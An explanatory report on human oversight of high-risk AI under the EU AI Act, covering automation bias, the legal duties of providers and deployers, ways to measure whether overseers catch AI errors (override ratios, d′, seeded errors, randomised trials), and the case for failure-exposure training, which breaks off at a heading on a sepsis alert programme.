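# Practical training and human oversight of high-risk AI: does it help people catch and override errors?

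## What human oversight is, and what the law asks of the people who do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check an AI system's outputs and giving them the power to step in when it is wrong. It matters most for high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include tools that read medical scans, match faces for the police, rank job applicants or flag welfare claims. People supervised automation in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories before AI, and researchers spent decades studying them. Researchers still disagree about how often supervisors notice a wrong output and act on it, and about how much training helps.

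*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, or bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist looks at the highlights, reads the images and decides, often in a hurry, whether the patient needs treatment. The radiologist is an overseer, meaning a person assigned to monitor an AI system's outputs and able to reject them. Overriding an output means replacing, reversing or disregarding it. The example also includes other overseers, such as a senior colleague who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. They work mostly from records rather than on the patient in front of them.

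A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when the tool marks a harmless bright spot as a bleed and the radiologist accepts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the tool leaves a real bleed unmarked and the radiologist sends the patient home. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output, even against other evidence, often underlies both errors. Complacency is checking the tool less than its risk of failure warrants. A radiologist who examines only the highlighted regions is complacent even on a day when the tool gets every scan right.

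Overseers can show automation bias without being lazy. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Overseers can also make the opposite mistake, trusting their own judgement too much and overriding correct outputs.

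### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the fullest legal model of this role. It divides the work between the provider, which makes the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Two annexes define which systems are high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, and Annex III covers sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

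Article 14 binds the provider. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that follows the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also deliver it in a form that enables the overseer to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
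- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a given system may not need all of them. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

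The AI Act is a product-safety law that mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU norm that mentions a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why the Act includes only this one. Their main criticism is that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider, which controls little beyond the interface and the instructions. The bias occurs at the deployer, which decides on workload, working environment and staffing.

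Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to comply by only stating in the manual that automation bias exists. They argue that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, a provider's measures have to make the bias less likely, so a notice that changes nobody's behaviour would fall short. This is an interpretation by two scholars, not settled law. They also warn that a provider that fills its interface with expressions of doubt can push overseers into rejecting sound outputs, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases are being decided.

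Article 26(2), as the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces it, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty is one sentence long and does not define "necessary", and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier think one should read the sentence together with Article 14. On that reading, which they call plausible, the training would have to deal with automation bias, at least where the deployer controls its causes.

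The "support" in that list is easy to overlook. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops involved only four groups of three and focused on interface design, so they didn't measure how many wrong grades participants missed. They do show that competence is of little use to overseers who have no time to apply it.

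### AI literacy, and the missing score

Article 4 sets a more general duty concerning AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The duty covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The EU legislator weakened it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to *support the development*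 of AI literacy, and a new sentence states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

Dropping the target from Article 4 may change less in practice than it appears to. Even under the old wording, organisations had no obligation to measure what employees know, according to a set of questions and answers published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, now says in *AI literacy* that organisations need no standardised course, certificate or AI officer. It still recommends refresher and role-specific training, and advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

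The amendment leaves Article 26(2) unchanged. The hospital no longer has to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy across its staff, but once the high-risk rules apply, it will still need radiologists with the necessary training to oversee the CT tool. The two articles impose separate duties, so a general AI course can't be assumed to satisfy both.

Neither article sets a score for catching errors. A hospital does not have to show that its radiologists spot eight in ten of the tool's mistakes, or any other share, before it puts them in charge. The same gap makes failures hard to prove afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision rarely demonstrates automation bias, since establishing a bias takes many data points, and that re-running an oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert testimony about working conditions,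 for instance on time stamps that reveal how long each decision took. (Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.)

Sometimes people cannot agree on what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. But inviting one more woman would have met it, so an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. If the overseer lets the output stand, it is hard to say whether that was automation bias or good sense.

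### Dates, and a standard that has moved

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III have been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products will start on 2 August 2028. Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The literacy duty in Article 4, the least demanding of the three articles, already applies. There is no enforcement record yet to show how strictly regulators will interpret "necessary training".

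The official reason for the delay is to give Europe's standards bodies time. A harmonised standard is a technical document that spells out how to meet a legal requirement. Once the Official Journal lists the standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to that requirement. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management. EN 18229-1 was meant to cover human oversight. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an expert article from the German engineering association VDE, still described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. But Part 1 now covers only logging, as the draft listed under CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, and human oversight has moved to Part 3, a draft numbered prEN 18229-3.

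DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the document, lists a draft issued on 7 August 2026 and open for public comment until 7 October. The draft's table of contents, which DIN has released, includes separate clauses on how an overseer disregards, overrides or reverses an output, and a clause on training material for overseers. It also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which both fit on a single page. The only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification. Headings are limited evidence of what the clauses contain, and the one on testing could turn out to be the most useful part of the document. But the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a hospital looking for a training syllabus may not find one there.

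Comments on the draft may also not be addressed until the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards, which lets the European standards bodies defer comments and skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), South Africa, Argentina, Bahrain and Uganda already enforce requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but their rules are less specific than the EU's Article 14.

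### When oversight is more than a role on paper

Oversight is formal when a named person has the power to override the tool, such as a radiologist whom a hospital gives a button for rejecting the tool's findings. That oversight is effective if it leads to better decisions than accepting the tool's findings would. It is symbolic if decisions are much the same as they would be without the radiologist, a situation courts have encountered in cases about token human review. Formal oversight can also make decisions worse, if the radiologist rejects more correct findings than incorrect ones. Telling these cases apart takes careful measurement, because a low number of overrides may only mean that the tool is excellent and leaves little to override.

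Symbolic oversight can be harmful. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. For example, a patient believes that a doctor has checked a scan, and the doctor is blamed for missing an error when a proper check was never feasible.

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet for oversight to work.

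Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button gives a factory worker causal power over a robot, unless the button is broken or the organisation ignores whoever presses it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. Sleep deprivation or boredom can destroy it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles will stop paying attention if nothing ever happens, however well they know the vehicles. The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer with racist views could override a university's admissions system to make its results worse.

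The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility as philosophers commonly define it, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This gives a test for scapegoating, because an overseer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not responsible for it, regardless of their job description.

The conditions are less useful as a checklist. An overseer has sufficient epistemic access when they know enough to achieve the aims of the role, which for a radiologist include noticing the tool's mistakes. Someone has to check whether the radiologist does notice them, because a certificate can't show this.

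According to Sterz and colleagues' analysis, Article 14 matches most of these conditions. The powers to override and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, understanding the system and its output corresponds to epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias relates to both epistemic access and self-control. Article 26(2) adds competence and training, which contribute to epistemic access, and authority, which contributes to causal power. Fitting intentions have hardly any counterpart in the text, which regulates conduct rather than motives.

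Sterz and colleagues hold that training "could, in principle, target all" four conditions. Trainees could learn to keep track of the situation, to notice when their attention slips, to carry out manoeuvres that widen their options, and to understand what the role demands of them. In practice, training plausibly supplies much of the epistemic access and part of the self-control. It can teach someone where the override button is and when to press it, but it cannot add a button to a system that lacks one or give a junior doctor the standing to use it. It also cannot remove time pressure, which Sterz and colleagues list as a threat to both epistemic access and causal power.

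Training can only partly shape overseers' intentions. A course can explain the role, but it will not remove a conflict built into the job, such as that of a personnel manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. Accountability can also discourage overseers from correcting errors. If they must file a report after every override and doubt they could justify one, they may accept an output they believe is wrong.

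### Five things called training

"Training" in Article 26(2) could mean almost anything from reading a slide to practicing on a simulator. At least five different activities are called training, and they require very different things of the radiologist using the CT tool.

| Activity | What the radiologist does | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Reads or hears that the tool makes mistakes and that people over-rely on it | That errors happen |
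| AI literacy course | Studies what AI systems can do, where they fail and what harm they can cause | General knowledge, not necessarily about this tool |
| Supervised practice on the task | Reads scans with the tool while an experienced colleague watches and corrects | How to operate the tool and interpret its output |
| Failure-exposure training | Reads scans that include real or staged failures of the tool, then gets feedback | What this tool's failures look like, and how easy they are to miss |
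| Recurrent testing with seeded errors | At intervals, meets known wrong outputs mixed in with normal ones | Whether the skill is still there |

A warning would satisfy the minimal reading of Article 14 that Laux and Ruschemeier fear. A literacy course fits Article 4, for which the Bundesnetzagentur accepts anything from self-study to multi-stage training. Neither is practical training, which means practice with the system that includes its failures. Practical training starts further down the table, and supervised practice qualifies only if the trainee happens to encounter a failure.

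A person who practises on a good tool may never see it fail. Suppose the CT tool errs on one scan in a hundred, independently from scan to scan. A radiologist who practises on 50 scans then has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no errors. Such practice teaches the radiologist the controls, but it may also start to produce learned carelessness. In failure-exposure training, the trainer chooses the failures, so seeing them doesn't depend on luck. Sterz and colleagues cite experimental work by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey to support the idea that people who face a system's errors in training can get better at identifying them later on the real system.

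A seeded error is a known wrong output that a trainer places among normal ones. Trainers can use seeded errors to teach during a training session. Using them in live work is more expensive than a course because it requires a safeguard to catch any missed error before it reaches a patient. But the hospital then learns what share of the planted errors each radiologist caught, a kind of figure that neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) requires it to have.

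## How to tell whether an overseer improves decisions

A hospital that has trained its radiologists to check the CT tool will probably have course certificates, feedback survey responses and a log of overrides. All of these could look excellent even if the radiologists miss most of the tool's errors. Effective oversight needs what the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To show that impact, the hospital needs a count of what overseers get right and wrong, and something to compare it with.

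### Certificates, surveys and override logs

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives a sample checklist item under which the overseer "has received adequate training". An auditor who sees a training certificate could tick this item whether the overseer catches nine errors in ten or none. The paper's alternative is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period, and to record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This costs far more and requires people who know how to run such studies. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

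Surveys have a different problem, because people's impressions follow their performance only loosely. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse in steps, from 90% correct on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and their confidence in these unaided answers fell even though their accuracy held steady. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly.

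*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice. It points out that someone can express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, which doesn't show whether they would notice its mistakes.

A low override rate can mean that the tool is excellent or that the overseer has stopped paying close attention, and the override log would look the same in both cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

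A higher override rate doesn't establish whether an overseer improves decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who override it one time in three. At that override rate, their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

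### When overriding reduces errors

For yes-or-no outputs, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", a short calculation shows what an overseer has to achieve. Rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, and rejecting a right output gives a wrong one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. The error rate with the overseer is then

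e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers AI errors that the overseer missed, and the second covers new errors from wrongful overrides. Without the overseer the error rate would simply be *e*. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e

If the tool is wrong on 5% of scans, it produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one. For overrides to reduce errors overall, the radiologist must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. The ratio must exceed 4 at an error rate of 20%, and 99 at an error rate of 1%. This is one reason systems more accurate than their overseers are so hard to oversee.

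Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 of them wrong. The table compares three radiologists, with invented but plausible rates.

| Overseer | h | f | Missed AI errors | Wrongful overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | – | – | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.04 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Trained, only more suspicious | 0.68 | 0.10 | 16 | 95 | 111 |
| Trained, more sensitive | 0.80 | 0.02 | 10 | 19 | 29 |

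The untrained radiologist catches half of the tool's errors, but the hospital would have made fewer errors by accepting every output. The suspicious radiologist has learned to distrust the tool's correct outputs as well as its wrong ones. Total errors rose from 63 to 111 after this course, yet it would look successful if evaluators counted only caught errors, because the catch rate rose from 50% to 68%. Only the third radiologist, with a ratio of 40, exceeds the threshold of 19.

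The override log would not have shown any of this. The untrained radiologist overrides 63 outputs (25 rightly and 38 wrongly) and the sensitive one 59, so their override rates are almost identical, even though one leaves more than twice as many errors as the other.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes the two kinds of training. According to its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, accuracy depends on both how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and how cautiously they respond. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by treating an error in the AI's output as the signal the overseer has to detect.

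On this account every output leaves the radiologist with some impression that something is off. Wrong outputs tend to leave a stronger impression than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between them. The response criterion is how strong the impression must be before the radiologist overrides. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 4% becomes about −1.75. (The formula assumes that both ranges are bell-shaped and equally wide.) The untrained radiologist has a d′ of 0 − (−1.75), or 1.75. The suspicious one has 0.47 − (−1.28), which is again 1.75. That course taught the radiologist nothing about which outputs are wrong and only lowered the criterion. The third radiologist has a d′ of about 2.9.

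Measuring h alone cannot distinguish these cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate*. Psychologists have long found that detection rates fall over a long shift, without knowing whether people see less or have become more reluctant to respond. The paper adds that many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ reliably. The same could easily happen in a hospital. If a radiologist reads 100 scans and never rejects a correct AI output, f is zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ has no usable value without a statistical correction or more scans.

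The course may not be to blame if d′ stays the same after training. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, note that overseers depend on the cues available to them, and practice doesn't help if right and wrong outputs look the same. The interface also matters. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how information design affects people who check data that an AI has extracted from documents.

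Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The previous section's shortlist of three women and four men is an error under the provider's 80% rule and arguably acceptable otherwise. Until the employer decides whether it is an error, nobody can score an overseer's decision to let the list stand as a hit or a miss, or calculate h.

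### When a missed error is worse than a wrongful override

So far every error has counted the same, and in medicine that is rarely right. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* notes that physicians typically give false positives and false negatives different significance because their consequences differ. Suppose that the 1,000 scans are ones the tool has marked clear. A missed AI error is then an untreated bleed, while a wrongful override means an unnecessary second look. If the hospital counts the missed error as 20 times worse, the costs are:

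- AI alone: 50 × 20 = 1,000
- Untrained: 25 × 20 + 38 = 538
- Only more suspicious: 16 × 20 + 95 = 415
- More sensitive: 10 × 20 + 19 = 219

The course that only added suspicion is now better than no course, as it is whenever a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful override. So whether "be more careful with this tool" is good advice depends on how bad each mistake is, and a hospital and a welfare office could reasonably answer differently. Greater sensitivity helps however the two mistakes are weighted, at least in this example, because the third radiologist makes fewer of both.

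With a missed error weighted by a factor *w*, the override condition becomes h/f > (1 − e)/(w × e). At a weight of 20, the bar drops from 19 to 0.95, so low that an overseer who rejected all 1,000 outputs without looking would beat the AI alone, with a weighted error total of 950 against 1,000. Because beating the AI alone proves little at such weights, the hospital should also ask whether a more cautious setting of the tool would do better than its radiologists.

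*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar split using payoffs. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker on the same task, and separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to not telling situations apart. This is easier to explain to a hospital board than d′, but someone still has to put a value on each outcome, and should do so before the results come in. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that in hindsight an organisation can justify any approach to oversight as the best possible option, and freely chosen values would make this easy.

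### Measurements that would show an effect

To test training convincingly, researchers need to record each decision before and after the overseer sees the AI output, plant errors in that output, compare the overseer and AI together with each working alone, and randomly assign some overseers to receive no training.

**Decisions before and after the AI output.** A radiologist first reads a scan unaided, then sees the AI tool's finding and may change the diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out how to score the result. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct and keeping the first decision is not. The two resulting rates are how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and how often they give up a wrong answer when the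 AI is right.

This doesn't measure reliance when the first decision already matches the AI's. If the radiologist and the tool both miss a bleed, the patient goes home untreated, but we can't tell whether the tool influenced the decision. According to Raees and Papangelis, one common scoring scheme counts this as over-reliance and another leaves it out, so two studies can report different results from the same behaviour.

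Asking overseers to answer before they see the AI's output also changes their task, since many normally see the output straight away. In the last block of Schlicker and colleagues' study, where all the advice was wrong, physicians who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had expected answering first to help physicians resist bad advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide both before and after the advice, so most of this evidence comes from a procedure that many workplaces don't use.

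**Seeded errors.** Planting known errors among an AI's outputs makes it possible to measure how often an individual overseer catches them. Natural errors are too rare and too hard to identify for this. Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 5%, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 scans to see that many, and someone would also have to find out which outputs were wrong. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious threats onto X-ray images of luggage.

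An evaluation has to mix the seeded errors with correct outputs to measure f. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI. Teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the given mark was too harsh, attributing it to an AI left the teachers' own marks 22% further from the fair one than attributing it to a colleague did. When it was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference. Because the direction of the error mattered here, an evaluation should report h separately for missed bleeds and false alarms. Every mark in this experiment was wrong, so it cannot show how often teachers would have replaced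 a correct mark with a wrong one.

Marks also fall on a scale, so a teacher can raise a wrong mark from a 5 to a 6 and still leave it wrong. A plain count of overrides would treat this as a success.

Seeding tests only the failures that the trainer thought of. It also makes errors more common than they are in live work, which may make overseers more suspicious than usual.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the person alone. When the AI was good, the physicians in their study failed the first criterion, because they were right 81% of the time with its help and the AI alone was right 90% of the time. When the AI got worse, the physicians were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they were without it, so they met the first criterion and failed the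 second.

An overseer's decisions should be compared with both the AI's and an unaided person's, because either comparison alone is too easy to pass. A doctor who ignores a bad tool will do better than the tool without overseeing anything, and one who accepts every output of an excellent tool will do better than an unaided doctor without contributing anything. People using AI do not reliably do better than the AI alone. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) counts 165 results in which they did better and 150 in which they did worse.

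Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to check whether some decisions were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk score based on age and criminal history recommends either cash bail or release without payment. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without payment. The study therefore randomised which of 1,891 hearings came with a recommendation. The share of people who would have stayed out of trouble is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The method gives only a range of possible results for the algorithm deciding alone.

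The judge departed from the recommendation in about 25% of the hearings that had one. The judge would probably have made many of these decisions anyway, because in hearings without a recommendation, the judge's decision differed from what the score would have recommended about 30% of the time. As an overseer, the judge tended to improve on the recommendations alone, mainly because they called for cash bail from people who would not have offended. But seeing the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate than deciding without them.

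An overseer who makes better decisions than the AI alone may still do worse than a system that splits the cases between people and the AI, so comparisons that leave out this option can miss the best alternative. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the best results came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest.

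**A randomised untrained group.** These measurements alone cannot show that training caused an improvement. If radiologists catch more errors in June than in March, the course may have helped, but so may three more months with the tool, easier scans or a software update. Randomly assigning some radiologists to train later controls for these other explanations. Ideally, the comparison group would spend the same time on a lecture or a warning, so that the trial tests whether practice itself made the difference. The trial should report h and f for both groups, because trained radiologists might catch more errors only because they have become more suspicious of the tool.

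Such a trial gives an average for the people who took part, on the day of the test. It cannot certify an individual radiologist. Trained staff may also pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, which would make the course look less effective than it is. A hospital with eight radiologists can learn little from comparing four trained radiologists with four untrained ones, however many scans each reads. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online, but they are rarely professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers.

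## The case that practical training makes oversight work

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, recommended practice on failures before modern AI existed. Some concluded from experiments with simulated process control that experiencing rare failures in training makes operators less complacent, though it may not remove the risk of complacency. Regulators and clinicians now recommend the same practice for people who oversee AI.

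### What regulators and clinicians recommend

The AI Act requires overseers to be trained but doesn't specify what their training should contain. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets out a minimum in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Overseers should learn roughly how the system works, how to approve or reject its outputs, and how to regain control of a decision. They should know the purpose of their role, including whether to watch more closely for false alarms or for missed problems. Where a task has no clear right answer, they need criteria for judging possible answers.

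The minimum also includes a sample of cases in which the system was wrong, with instruction on how to respond to at least the most common failures. The EDPS reasons that "direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias". It supports this with one study of process control, a setting quite different from a welfare office or a hospital ward.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes beyond studying failed cases to include practice, with scenario exercises built on known failures, periodic tests of overseers without the system, and simulated anomalies at regular intervals. For each anomaly, the organisation would record how accurately and how fast the overseer responded. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and creates no duty to do any of this.

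Clinicians have made similar proposals. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of eye doctors and aviation experts, want simulations in which the AI fails, to teach clinicians "when to trust, when to question, and when to override" it. They would add unannounced "surprise breaks" from the AI and a minimum amount of unaided work. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) recommends "simulation with intentionally erroneous AI recommendations" for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes exercises in which learners find and correct planted misconfigurations.

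### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind these proposals comes down to four claims:

1. Overseers miss errors largely because they trust the system more than its record warrants.
2. Experiencing failures changes trust more than being told about them.
3. Checking is a skill that improves with practice and feedback.
4. Other dangerous trades already train in this way.

Misplaced trust seems to explain many missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For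 the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but even these radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

Doctors don't always defer to AI, though. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an AI display that recommended doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. Without any special training, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. These doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to spot than a plausible but wrong mammogram rating, so overtrust may matter most when errors look reasonable.

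The evidence for the claim about experience is weaker than its advocates sometimes imply. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they were then willing to pay for its help. Seeing a system fail evidently changes how people value it, but this comparison was between different error rates, so it doesn't establish that a clear warning would have had less effect.

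Ordinary use can also give people a false impression of what a system can do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, grew so comfortable while testing Autopilot that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. When Tesla later changed the software after a recall of two million vehicles, drivers got a text summary they could skip. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, because drivers who learn only from their own trips can misjudge the car's abilities. Staged failures are meant to correct such misjudgments.

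Exposing trainees to AI errors may not be enough either. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study, physicians' trust barely fell as the AI went from mostly right to always wrong. Trainees probably need someone to tell them, case by case, when the system has misled them.

In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that checking is a separate skill from writing. They discuss AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Trainees have to select and connect the facts when they write a note themselves, but a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly. A doctor who writes good notes may therefore be poor at reviewing them, particularly because the most common error in AI drafts is an omission, which leaves nothing on the page to notice. They looked at public information from 25 leading US medical schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum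 that explicitly covered these tools.

Eye-tracking data from Festor and colleagues' ward suggest what such practice could improve. The 19 doctors with usable recordings looked 37% more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But they did not look more at the patient monitor or the chart, where they could have found out what was wrong. A trainer can teach doctors to check these sources. Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026) write in *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care* that "Simulation can make verification teachable." They describe a drill in which a team traces the main claims in an AI-written patient summary back to the source data, looks for what is missing and decides what would justify stopping to escalate.

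Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators and airports test their screeners with planted threats, so the method is at least feasible. Ong and colleagues mention two smaller examples from medicine. Eye surgeons rehearse an uncommon but serious complication in drills, and a UK programme regularly tests the people who grade diabetic eye scans. They also point out that engineers gave older safety-critical automation explicit failure modes and standard alerts, whereas a language model can be wrong in confident prose. This weakens the comparison with flying, because it is easier to write a simulator exercise for a failure that someone has already listed.

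### A programme for a sepsis alert

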